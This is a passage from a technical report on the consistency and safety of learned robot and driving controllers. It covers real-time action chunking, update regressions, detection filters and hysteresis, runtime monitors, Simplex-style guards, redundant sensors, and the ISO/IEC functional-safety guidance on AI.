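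Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, developed real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk continue the old one. They used the robot model π0.5 to control two arms with chunks of 50 actions at 50 actions per second. Suppose the robot carries out 25 actions from each chunk before switching, and computing a new chunk takes as long as six actions:

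- **Actions 1 to 6.** The robot will have carried out these actions from the old chunk by the time the new one is ready, so the method fixes them at their old values.
- **Actions 7 to 25.** Both chunks cover these. The method pulls the new actions towards the old ones with a weight that falls from 0.88 to almost 0.
- **Actions 26 to 50.** The old chunk doesn't reach this far, so the model generates them freely.

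The model still starts from random numbers, but the fixed actions steer it towards a movement that fits them. An arm that has begun to move past the cup on the left will therefore usually continue on the left.

The researchers ran 480 trials on six tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts. Real-time chunking worked equally well with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay. A robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower as the delay grew. With averaged chunks, the arms oscillated strongly enough at both added delays to trigger the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking needs no retraining, but it lengthened each computation from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

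Other researchers have moved the extra work into training. In *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026), a robot trained this way succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 6 for the original model, and placed about 60% more objects per minute. Ten trials are too few to be confident about the difference in success.

### When steadiness hides a real change

Anything that makes an output slower to change can also delay a change that should happen. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, and the detector's score for a person jumps from 0.1 to 0.8. A single-frame detector with a threshold of 0.50 reports the child immediately. The average of the last nine scores passes 0.50 only on the sixth frame, half a second later at ten frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in that time. A trained multi-frame model can learn to react faster to a sudden, strong signal,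 but only if its training data includes enough such events.

Robots that use action chunks have a similar delay. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that when a robot computes its next chunk while moving, its average reaction time is the computing time plus half the time between new chunks. If computing takes 100 milliseconds and the robot carries out 25 actions per chunk at 50 actions per second, the average is 100 + 250 = 350 milliseconds, and the worst case is 600. Joining the chunks more smoothly doesn't shorten these times.

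In *πR²*, Park and Tulsiani (2026) measured the effect on a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. The tasks included catching a falling book, and standing a box upright against a wall and inserting it into a row of books. They also tested their own method, which updates the robot's joint positions and fingertip forces about every 40 milliseconds while the images lag.

| Method | Caught the book | Inserted the box |
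|---|---|---|
| Pausing between chunks | 4 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Averaging overlapping chunks | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Real-time chunking, built in during training | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Park and Tulsiani's method | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The gap between 11 and 2 catches is very unlikely to be luck, but one as large as the gap between 11 and 5 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The researchers also found that real-time chunking made it harder to recover from a mistake, because the fixed actions biased the robot toward continuing its recent motion. In a third task, real-time chunking reacted late to contact and pressed on a book with about 120 newtons, compared with 50 newtons with the researchers' method.

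In cars, the danger is greatest when the speed has to change. Liu and colleagues point out that a plan made half a second earlier may be based on a speed that is wrong once the car brakes, stops or restarts. Their planner learns how much of its previous plan to keep. On 189 moments from 16 scenes with such speed changes, it had a collision rate of 1.49%, compared with 3.08% for their own re-run of MomAD, and was slightly steadier. This suggests that a planner can be both steady and responsive, but the difference in collisions amounts to only about three of the 189 moments. On the full test set, their planner did better when it kept one past plan (0.66% collisions) than two (0.83%) or four (0.87%).

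Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found a more serious failure in the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. In 24 simulated scenes, a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model slowed by about 2 m/s on average but still hit the stopped car in 13 scenes. In a separate test on recorded drives, removing the record of the car's own past motion changed the planned speed and distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The model's internal representation did contain the obstacle, and a simple decoder could reliably detect it there. When the researchers gave the model the obstacle's exact position and used it to steer path generation, collisions fell from 13 to zero, though a car on the road would have to estimate that position itself.

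The evidence on slower tasks is more reassuring. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten robot models in a simulator and ran each case three times: with no change, with a change present from the start of an instruction, and with the same change introduced while the robot was moving. Changes lowered every model's success rate, by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. When the change was a moved object or a new obstacle, its timing made no detectable difference (−0.6 points, 95% interval −2.2 to +0.9). However, the robots had up to 360 steps for each instruction, so a late reaction rarely mattered, whereas a driver approaching a child has less time to react.

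Engineers therefore need to measure how quickly a system reacts as well as how steady it is. *OnCue* (2026) generates simulated tests in which a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle emerges from behind an obstruction and leaves the car one, two or three seconds to respond. For one planner, collisions fell sharply as the car had more time to respond. A smoothing method that adds half a second of delay would use up half of a one-second window.

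### Updates that keep what already worked

An update can also make a model wrong where it was right, which is called a negative flip. Positive-congruent training, proposed by Yan and colleagues, discourages this. The new model learns from the correct labels but is also penalized for departing from the old model's outputs. The penalty is heavier on examples the old model got right, because equal weights would teach the new model to copy the old one's mistakes as readily as its correct outputs. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips fell further, with no loss of accuracy, if the old model was an ensemble, but this helps only a company that planned for it before the first release. When an update adds new labels, the training method of Ricci and colleagues aims to preserve the margins between the old ones.

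None of these methods removes every negative flip, so a release still needs a case-by-case comparison:

1. They run the old version twice on the same recorded scenes to find out how many results change by chance.
2. They run the new version on those scenes, as compressed for the vehicle's chip, and list every scene where the result changed.
3. They review each negative flip and judge how much harm it could do.

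The first step matters because outcomes can change even without an update. In Pakdamansavoji's controls, 283 of 293 repeat runs with no change were bit-for-bit identical, and 3 ended with a different outcome on at least one instruction. At that rate, about 10 scenes in 1,000 would change outcome.

Engineers then have to decide which negative flips to accept. Rejecting every update that has one would leave old errors unfixed. If an update fixes 70 scenes and breaks 2, blocking it may do more harm than releasing it, unless one of the 2 involves a pedestrian. As with clean test runs, finding no negative flips in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes doesn't rule out a rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 new errors for every million scenes that a fleet meets.

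Engineers should also record when each version starts to brake, as well as whether it avoids a collision. A new version that smooths its outputs more could brake 0.3 seconds later and still pass every recorded scene, but fail in a scene with less room to stop.

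## How can the system stay safe when the model is unsteady?

Even a steadier model will sometimes change its output for no good reason, so engineers also design the rest of the machine to tolerate such changes. They can delay action until the output is the same for several frames, add a separate check that raises an alarm, let a simpler controller take over, or add a second channel that works differently. Each method has drawbacks, and most still depend on the machine sensing its surroundings correctly.

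### Waiting for several frames to agree

The simplest protection is a filter between the model and the brakes. An M-of-N rule lets a car brake only after the detector has found a pedestrian in at least M of the last N frames. This keeps a single false detection from triggering the brakes and a single missed frame from canceling a real detection.

The rule delays braking. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 m while it waits for ten frames at ten frames per second. Stopping from that speed at a constant 7 m/s² takes another 29 m, so the wait increases the stopping distance by more than two-thirds.

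Shorter rules cost much less. Suppose a detector falsely finds a pedestrian in 1% of frames on an empty road and misses a real one in 10% of frames, and that errors are independent:

| Rule | Average time between false triggers | Average frames needed to react to a real pedestrian | Extra distance at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single detection | 10 seconds | 1.1 | None |
| 2 of the last 3 frames | 8.5 minutes | 2.2 | 2.3 m |
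| 3 of the last 5 frames | 5 hours | 3.3 | 4.5 m |
| 10 frames in a row | Practically never | 18.7 | 35 m |

Requiring ten detections in a row costs 35 m, not 20 m, because every missed frame restarts the count.

Real errors are not independent, so these figures overstate how well the short rules work. A shadow that looks like a person for half a second produces five false detections in a row, which satisfies both rules. Misses also come in runs, as the earlier calculation of long gaps showed. Engineers therefore need to choose M and N by testing them on recorded video.

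The car can also brake gently while it waits. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during the one-second wait, it then needs about 6.5 m less to stop. If the detection turns out to be false, the car has slowed by only 4.5 mph, and the gap to a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has shrunk by about 3 m.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

A home thermostat may switch the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20 °C. Engineers call this hysteresis, and it works for detectors too. In the earlier example, a distant pedestrian's score averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the output changed nearly four times a second with a single threshold of 0.50. If braking starts above 0.50 but stops only below 0.40, the brakes release only when the score falls four standard deviations below its average. If frames are independent, that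 happens about once every 53 minutes.

The second threshold also prolongs false alarms. Suppose a plastic bag scores 0.45 on average, with the same variation. Its score rises above 0.50 in about one in 20 frames, so the car soon starts braking. It falls below 0.40 just as rarely, so each time the car starts braking, it continues for about two seconds on average. The car would brake about half the time the bag is in view.

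Combining the two methods helps. If the car starts braking only after three of the last five scores exceed 0.50, the bag triggers the brakes about once every two and a half minutes, so the car will usually pass it without braking.

The right settings depend on which mistake is worse. A robot arm can usually stop with little harm, so engineers can make it stop quickly and restart slowly. Settings for a car in fast traffic are harder to choose, because unnecessary braking endangers the driver behind.

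### Monitors that check outputs over time

A filter changes what the machine does with an output, while a runtime monitor leaves the output alone and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The simplest kind of monitor counts how often an object disappears and reappears. It can detect this flicker only once the object is back, so it never raises an alarm if the detector loses a pedestrian permanently.

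It is better to flag the disappearance itself. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true over time:

◇[1,5] seen → (seen ∨ left)

The rule is that a pedestrian detected in any of the previous five frames must either be detected in the current frame or have left the camera's view. The monitor checks this rule in every frame and raises an alarm as soon as it is broken. The rule can't help with a pedestrian that the detector has missed in every frame.

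Other rules set limits on physical quantities, for example "the robot has stayed at least 2 m from the nearest person over the last five checks". For these rules, the monitor can report a margin as well as whether the rule was met. If the distances were 3.1, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.3 m, the margin is 0.3 m, because the closest distance was 0.3 m more than the 2 m minimum.

A monitor that estimates distance from camera images also has to allow for its own errors. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained model's estimates with the true values in recorded episodes to find an error limit that a chosen share of episodes stays within. If that limit is 0.4 m, the guaranteed margin in the example falls to −0.1 m, and the monitor raises an alarm. The guarantee held in the paper's tests on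 real driving data from Waymo, but it depends on new situations resembling the recorded ones.

Some conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the object", are hard to express as a distance or speed. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for engineers to define them with reference images. A trained model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the condition counts as true when the numbers for the current camera image are close enough to those for a reference image.

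The threshold for "close enough" determines the balance between missed events and false alarms. In a simulated driving task, at the setting with the best overall balance, the system recognised 83% of the moments when the car was in a target area, and 87% of its reports were correct. At a more cautious setting, it recognised 93% of those moments, but only 79% of its reports were correct.

### Robots whose successive plans disagree

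When a robot plans in overlapping action chunks, comparing two successive chunks where they overlap gives a useful warning signal with almost no extra computation. Large differences suggest that the model is unsure what to do.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure this disagreement in three steps:

1. They calculate the average distance between the hand positions in the two plans where they overlap.
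2. They divide this by how far the new plan moves the hand, because a 1 cm difference matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one.
3. They average the result over time, since a single change of plan is often harmless.

Tests of the method used physical robots doing six tasks, with about 80 attempts per task. Each monitor received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it flagged failures without flagging successes. With the robot model π0.5, the disagreement signal scored between 0.60 and 0.99. STAC, an earlier method by Agia and colleagues that compares whole distributions of possible actions, scored between 0.61 and 0.92, and did worse on four of the six tasks. STAC was also too slow to run live because it has to generate many alternative plans at each step (32 in this test).

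Seligmann and colleagues then added a second signal, which measures how much the model's internal representation differs from those in its training data. Together, the two signals lengthened each computation from 77 to 78 milliseconds. *ActProbe* (2026) also uses the difference between successive chunks, which it combines with the overall size of the planned movements. It needs no access to the model's internal state.

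A model can also fail consistently. Seligmann and colleagues note that their method can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and they warn against relying on it alone for safety around people. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks video of the robot for progress on the task.

Methods that make a robot steadier may weaken this signal. Real-time chunking forces the start of each new chunk to match the previous one, so the two will agree more closely even when the model is uncertain. Engineers who use both would need to measure the disagreement before the joining step.

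### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Published detection scores can be misleading because failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones, often until time runs out. A monitor that reports its highest reading from the whole attempt therefore has more chances to give a high one when the robot fails. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a monitor that checked consistency over time and separated failures from successes perfectly in 500 simulated attempts, but it attributes such scores partly to this effect.

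Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found that simply counting how many chunks the robot had used also gave a perfect score. When they used only the early part of each attempt, one monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

They also asked whether acting on an alarm helped. The monitor they studied most closely raises an alarm when a robot's hand has hardly moved for some time. In simulated tasks, it caught 87.9% of failures and gave a false alarm in 7.25% of successful attempts. Each alarm stopped the robot and reset the task. The researchers assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as a reset.

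The result is easiest to see over 1,000 attempts, of which about 137 would fail:

- **Correct alarms.** The monitor stops 121 failing attempts early. This saves only the time left on each attempt, worth about 0.09 resets, or 11 resets in total.
- **False alarms.** It also stops 63 attempts that would have succeeded. Each of these costs about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt, or 78 in total.

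The monitor therefore wastes about seven times as much as it saves. It would break even only if its false-alarm rate were 1.01%. Stopping every attempt at a fixed step, without using the sensors, came much closer to breaking even. In the main tests, none of the four kinds of monitor clearly did better than never intervening. One kind saved more than it wasted in three of six tests on a deliberately weakened robot, which failed much more often.

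This result depends heavily on how much damage a failure does. All the failures in the study were attempts that ran out of time, so a missed failure did no damage. If each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the same calculation would give a break-even rate of about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. For a machine that can injure someone, a much higher false-alarm rate could be acceptable if the alarm comes before the injury.

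Many alarms came too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulation at many points in each attempt and restarted it from those points to see whether the robot could still succeed. Only 14 of 66 failures had any point from which continuing gave at least an even chance of success. A scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, let go of the object if necessary and backed away, raised that number to 33. The last such point typically came at step 44 without the recovery and at step 64 with it, while the monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average. The same recovery made things worse for the weakened robot, so engineers have to test a monitor together with the response it triggers.

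*ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the camera images and the robot's actions fit together, tries to repair any mismatch, and stops safely if it can't. Across 40 simulated tasks, it restored 93.7% of the success rate lost when parts of the image were covered.

### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they don't trust by pairing it with one they do. It works as follows:

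1. The untrusted controller, which may be a large trained model, proposes an action.
2. A simple controller, which engineers have verified thoroughly, stands ready. It may do nothing more than brake or hold a position.
3. Before the action takes effect, the switching logic works out what state the machine would be in after one more cycle.
4. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

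The untrusted controller's proposals can vary freely, as long as each one leaves room for the simple controller to recover. Engineers then have to prove only that the simple controller keeps the machine in a safe state. ENEOS uses a similar arrangement at its chemical plant.

In driving, a safety envelope can set a minimum gap to the car ahead. If both cars brake, the gap must cover the distance travelled before the rear car's brakes act, plus its stopping distance, minus the stopping distance of the car in front:

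gap = v × t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the delay before the rear car brakes, and b and B are the rates at which the two cars slow down. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 15 + 75 − 56 = 34 m. If the model outputs a command to accelerate when the gap is 34 m, the envelope overrides it.

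The calculation is simple enough to verify, but it depends on accurate inputs. If the car ahead is standing still, u is zero and the gap must be 90 m. If a sensor reported the stationary car as moving, the envelope would be 56 m too short, and if the detector missed the car entirely, there would be no gap to check.

The F-16 avoids most of this problem with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to climb clear, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. Here the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. The ground doesn't move, so the system needs only an accurate map and the aircraft's position and motion, not a trained model that recognises objects.

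A safety envelope also lets engineers collect evidence about a model before they rely on it. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes running the model either inside an envelope or in shadow mode, where it has no control over the machine. Engineers would record its failures separately for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night.

### Two channels that miss the same pedestrian

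A second detector could catch what the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. If their misses are correlated, the rate is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each detector's miss rate and ρ is the correlation, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones:

| Correlation | Pedestrians missed by both |
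|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes a joint miss 11 times as likely as it would be with independent detectors. The second detector still prevents 89% of the first one's misses, so it is worth having, but it would be a mistake to claim the 0.01% joint miss rate for independent detectors in a safety case.

Diversity, meaning the use of channels that work in different ways, can make their failures less correlated. A laser scanner may detect a person in a dark coat whom a camera misses, whereas two cameras running different models will probably both have trouble. But engineers can't easily prove how low the correlation is. To show with 95% confidence that two detectors together miss no more than 0.01% of pedestrians, they would need about 30,000 varied test cases without a joint miss.

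In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse channels are generally more reliable than a single one. However, they argue that engineers can't feasibly verify that failures are independent to the degree safety requires, and have no strong reason to believe they are. Some situations are hard for every detector. Their example is a 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise car, a scene that probably appeared in no training set.

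How engineers combine the channels also matters. If a car brakes when either detector finds a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but also brakes for every false detection by either one. If it brakes only when both agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses nearly 2% of pedestrians, about twice as many as one detector alone.

Combining sensors can even create flicker. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Uber's car in the Tempe crash used cameras, radar and a laser scanner, and a priority scheme selected which sensor's classification to use. The label changed both when a sensor's own classification changed and when the scheme switched sensors.

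### Guards that need to see for themselves

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "guard" for a component that checks a model and can override it. They argue that engineers can't understand a large trained model well enough to certify it for critical uses, so engineers should trust the model as little as possible and put their effort into a guard that is simple enough to understand.

This works well when the guard can measure everything it needs with ordinary instruments. One of their examples is an uncrewed aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. They also suggest changing the task to make a guard possible, for example by running an automated shuttle bus on its own track so that it doesn't need to recognise other traffic.

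A car on an ordinary road is much harder to guard. A guard can check the model's planned path against the positions of other road users, but a trained model usually has to detect them first. If that model misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on it won't block a path that would hit that pedestrian.

Engineers can give the guard its own simple sensing, such as radar connected to emergency braking. In a shorter paper, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that engineers could certify such a guard for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. They list four objections:

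- It may brake for nothing, or when the car was already about to steer around the obstacle.
- It brakes hard when slowing slightly a little earlier might have been enough.
- It gives no protection against other hazards, such as a collision from the side.
- Its braking may itself cause a rear-end collision.

Bloomfield and Rushby also reply to the third objection. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second before a collision a car can do little except brake or swerve. A small set of simple guards might therefore cover most cases, whatever went wrong earlier. This is plausible for slow traffic, where braking late can still prevent a collision, but less convincing at highway speed, where the stopping distance can exceed the range at which a simple sensor reliably recognises an obstacle.

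They recommend several layers of protection, as in nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, a second steps in to keep it within limits, and a third shuts it down. The second system is not relied on to guarantee safety, but it reduces how often the third has to act. Suppose a car's main model classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. As the car gets closer, the emergency system detects an unknown obstacle and brakes hard. An intermediate system could have detected the obstacle earlier and moved the car into another lane.

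The intermediate system could use a trained model with an easier task. It doesn't need to distinguish cars from bicycles if it keeps a generous safety margin around every object. The changing labels in Tempe would not have directly affected such a system, but it would still have needed to track the woman's movement to predict that she would enter the car's lane.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs, and the four they consider strongly assurable all include a conventional backup guard. They also suggest using several backup guards, each suited to particular conditions, such as city traffic or open highway. A selector would choose between them, but it could itself switch back and forth when the conditions are unclear.

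Their conclusion is strongest for machines whose limits engineers can measure directly, such as a tank with a level sensor or a robot behind a fence. In cars, a guard lets engineers rely less on the main model, but they must then place some trust in the guard's own perception. The guard still helps because avoiding obstacles is simpler than driving, and it can fail in different ways from the main model.

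### Machines with no safe state to stop in

These designs assume that the fallback is safe. For many factory robots it is, because cutting the power stops them, but many other machines have no such option:

- An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land.
- A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power, possibly onto someone.
- Some chemical reactions need cooling even after operators stop feeding them.
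- A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling has to keep working.

A car that stops in a fast lane at night is a hazard, as the Philadelphia crash showed, so its fallback has to keep steering and sensing until the car reaches the hard shoulder or another safe place. That requires a second computer, power supply and set of sensors that still work after the first ones fail, which makes the simple controller considerably more complex.

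A monitor has to compare options when each carries some risk. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated aircraft landing while vehicles move on the ground. The aircraft can abort the landing, but must then fly around and try again. The paper's monitor estimates the probability of a collision from noisy observations and raises an alarm when that probability exceeds a chosen level.

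The monitor learns how the vehicles move from simulated examples. Where it has few examples, it uses a range of probabilities instead of a single number and assumes the worst case within that range. In a simulation of two robots, a monitor without these ranges underestimated the risk in almost half of cases, while the cautious monitor almost never did. The cautious monitor was slower, taking 20 milliseconds per estimate compared with 1.8 milliseconds in a similar simulation. On the largest airport simulations, none of the monitors produced accurate estimates.

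### Switching back and forth

A fallback can introduce a new kind of inconsistency if the machine keeps switching into and out of it. Suppose a car is following another at the minimum gap of 34 m. The model accelerates slightly, so the guard takes over and brakes. The gap grows to 34.1 m, the guard returns control, and the model accelerates again. If the guard checks the gap ten times a second, the car could switch controllers several times a second. Switching quickly between two controllers can produce growing swings even if each is stable on its own.

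The remedy is the same as for a flickering detector. The guard takes over when the gap falls to 34 m but returns control only after the gap has stayed above, say, 40 m for two seconds. The car therefore drives more cautiously than necessary for a while after each intervention.

Frequent false alarms cause similar trouble. A monitor that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If 0.1% of checks on a safe road give a false alarm, the car enters its fallback up to 36 times an hour. To keep false alarms to one in 100 hours of driving, the monitor could give a false alarm on no more than one in 3.6 million checks. An M-of-N rule, which triggers the fallback only when at least M of the last N checks raise an alarm, can help, but it delays the response to real danger.

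If the fallback is a human driver, frequent false alarms can also teach that driver to ignore the real ones. Engineers should therefore compare how often the fallback takes over on ordinary roads before and after each software update. If the number of takeovers doubles, either the new model is proposing more unsafe actions or the guard has become more prone to false alarms. Engineers can investigate both possibilities before anyone is hurt.

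## What do standards and regulators require?

Standards bodies and regulators could limit inconsistent behaviour by setting a number, such as the longest time a detector may fail to detect a pedestrian. They could also prescribe steps for the manufacturer to follow, or let the manufacturer decide how consistent the system must be. The international report on AI and functional safety and the official guidance on AI in industrial plants, neither of which is binding, focus on steps. They describe what to test and how to design the system, but let the responsible company decide how much variation is acceptable.

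### AI inside a safety function, or outside it

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, is a technical report by two international standards bodies. It describes risks and methods but does not set requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged in 2024 under the same title. According to ISO/IEC, established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

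The report covers three uses of AI:

- **AI performs a safety function.** For example, a detector triggers a car's emergency brakes.
- **A conventional safety function guards a machine that AI controls.** For example, a light barrier cuts a robot's power when someone walks in.
- **AI helps engineers design a safety function.** For example, a model suggests test cases.

It then grades each use by how directly the AI can affect safety. The examples in this table are illustrative:

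| Level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the running safety system, able to decide automatically | A detector that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | In the running safety system, unable to decide automatically | A model that diagnoses a worn brake sensor |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes code for an emergency stop |
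| B2 | Only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | A tool that helps design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A driving model whose mistakes make a separate guard step in |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model on a separate computer that schedules cleaning |

Level C matters for inconsistency because an unsteady model can mean that a guard has to act more often. Suppose a guard fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If each machine's guard has to act once a year with a steady model, 1,000 machines will have about one unprotected event a year between them. If it has to act once a week with an unsteady model, they will have about 52, although the guard is just as reliable.

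ISO/IEC also sorts the technology itself into classes:

- **Class I.** Engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose values engineers chose by hand may qualify.
- **Class II.** Existing standards cover only part of what safety needs, but engineers can identify extra methods that cover the rest.
- **Class III.** Nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

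One product can contain technology of several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network is more likely to be Class II or III. At level D, ordinary safety methods are enough for any class because the AI can't affect the safety function. At every other level, the report gives no accepted route to approval for Class III technology.

The boundary between Classes II and III is therefore the most important one for a detector that triggers brakes, and it depends on judgement. A maker who believes extra testing is sufficient will put the detector in Class II, but a sceptical assessor could put it in Class III.

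The scheme allows models that keep learning while in use only at level D. All the other levels assume that learning ends before the machine goes into service. Otherwise, the model would gradually stop behaving like the one that engineers tested.

### Stable results and repeated tests

ISO/IEC describes properly tested behaviour as "ideally deterministic and repeatable". It attributes the apparent unpredictability of AI mainly to complex surroundings. A deterministic model may still seem to behave randomly, because engineers can't test it in every situation it will meet. This describes a camera's object detector well, but not models with a random step, such as Alpamayo and π0.5.

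The closest thing to a consistency requirement is one of four questions about test data. Engineers first list the hazards and the situations that could cause them. For each one, they ask whether:

1. the data include that hazard
2. the data cover all reasonable variations of the situation
3. the data are large and diverse enough
4. the results stay stable across inputs that a person would put in the same group.

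For the hazard "pedestrian at night", engineers could take one image and make 20 versions with slight noise, small shifts and small changes in brightness. The fourth question is whether the detector finds the pedestrian in all of them. This question has no pass mark, so the maker decides whether 19 out of 20 is good enough. The test data also include the correct answers, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in all 20 versions would fail even though it is stable.

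The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists several ways to improve stability. Engineers can choose the smallest model that does the job, because large ones can be too sensitive to small changes. They can also measure how far an input can change before the label flips, which is the g/L margin calculated earlier. The text calls this an emerging discipline.

It advises engineers to repeat the final on-site test of a safety stop several times and check statistically that the results stay within a set limit. For a function that detects people, it instead recommends a large collection of test cases, sized to match the target failure rate. A model with a random step needs both, because testing many different scenes once each doesn't show how much the result varies on any one scene.

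An annex reviewing the software measures in IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard, finds that a fixed processing cycle with a guaranteed maximum time applies to AI as well. A planner that usually takes 80 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 would therefore have a problem even if every path it produced were correct.

If a system explains its decisions, its explanations should be reproducible too. That would be difficult for Alpamayo R1, whose written explanations sometimes changed with ordinary camera noise.

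### What an update requires

IEC 61508 already has measures for changing software. Engineers check the part they changed and every part it affects, and they may have to revalidate the complete system, depending on the impact. ISO/IEC considers these measures suitable for AI.

Safety requirements are harder to apply to a trained model than to conventional software. In conventional software, engineers usually write a separate protection for each risk and can test each one alone. In a neural network, training data added to reduce one risk can change how the model handles another. If a manufacturer adds 5,000 images of cyclists at night, the new version may become worse at recognising wheelchair users by day. The change could affect any of the model's behaviour, so engineers have to repeat all the safety tests, not only those about cyclists.

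The annex recommends writing a protocol before the first release that lists the events that could trigger a change and what engineers will do in each case. A new sensor is one such event, because slightly different electrical characteristics can shift the model's inputs. Compressing a model also calls for a careful check of what it has lost.

None of these requirements sets a maximum negative flip rate. A maker could follow every step, find that an update breaks 20 scenes that used to work, and still release the update by explaining in the safety case why the risk is acceptable.

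### Turning a failure target into a test

The report accepts that engineers can't prove a firm upper limit on a neural network's error rate. They can only estimate a maximum with a stated level of confidence, and the estimate holds only if the test data resemble real use. The report advises makers to work backwards from the failure rate allowed for the whole system.

Suppose a car's emergency braking is allowed one dangerous failure per million hours, and the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours. The braking can then fail in at most one of every 100,000 such situations. By the rule for clean test runs, engineers need to test about 300,000 varied situations without a failure to support the claim that it meets this limit.

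If an independent guard catches 99 of every 100 misses by the model, the model can be allowed to fail in one situation out of 1,000, and 3,000 test situations without a failure are enough to support that rate. Engineers need only about 300 more to support the claim about the guard. This explains why ISO/IEC prefers a design that tolerates failures to one that relies only on a better model. It suggests a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps the AI within limits, or several models that vote, and notes that one of these may be enough.

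This benefit disappears if the guard and the model fail together. For channels that use several neural networks, the report suggests using simulation to show that they have no common causes of failure. That is optimistic, because simulation can find shared failures but can't rule them out.

The report advises including rare but serious events in test sets in proportion to their risk, not their frequency. If snow accounts for 0.1% of driving but 10% of the risk, a set of 1,000 test scenes would include 100 in snow instead of one. A model that fails in ten of the snow scenes and none of the others has a failure rate of 1% in the test but about 0.01% in ordinary driving. Both figures are correct, but a maker that published only the second would hide a serious weakness.

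### The successor to TR 5469

A new series will replace much of this description with requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, numbered TS 22440, has three parts:

- **Part 1** contains requirements. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, notes that engineers should use them together with existing functional safety standards.
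- **Part 2** contains guidance.
- **Part 3** contains examples.

ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Voting and comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft is still some way from publication, because the drafting group must address the comments and the members must then approve a final text.

The group brings together the international committees for AI and for functional safety. Its proposal for Part 2, which BSI published in Britain as *New Work Item Proposal*, lists the unpredictability of AI in complex situations among the problems to address but does not propose a way to measure it.

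Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, gives an insider's view of the series in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Kindermann criticises developers who put data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well. The group is moving towards asking them for three things safety engineers already provide: managed requirements, control over which version of everything is in use, and solid proof that the concept works.

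Version control would also supply some of the records that engineers need to replay an incident or find out why two cars behave differently.

Kindermann also sees a downside to waiting. An engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but in future, engineers might have to explain why they did not use AI that could have prevented an accident.

### Road vehicles

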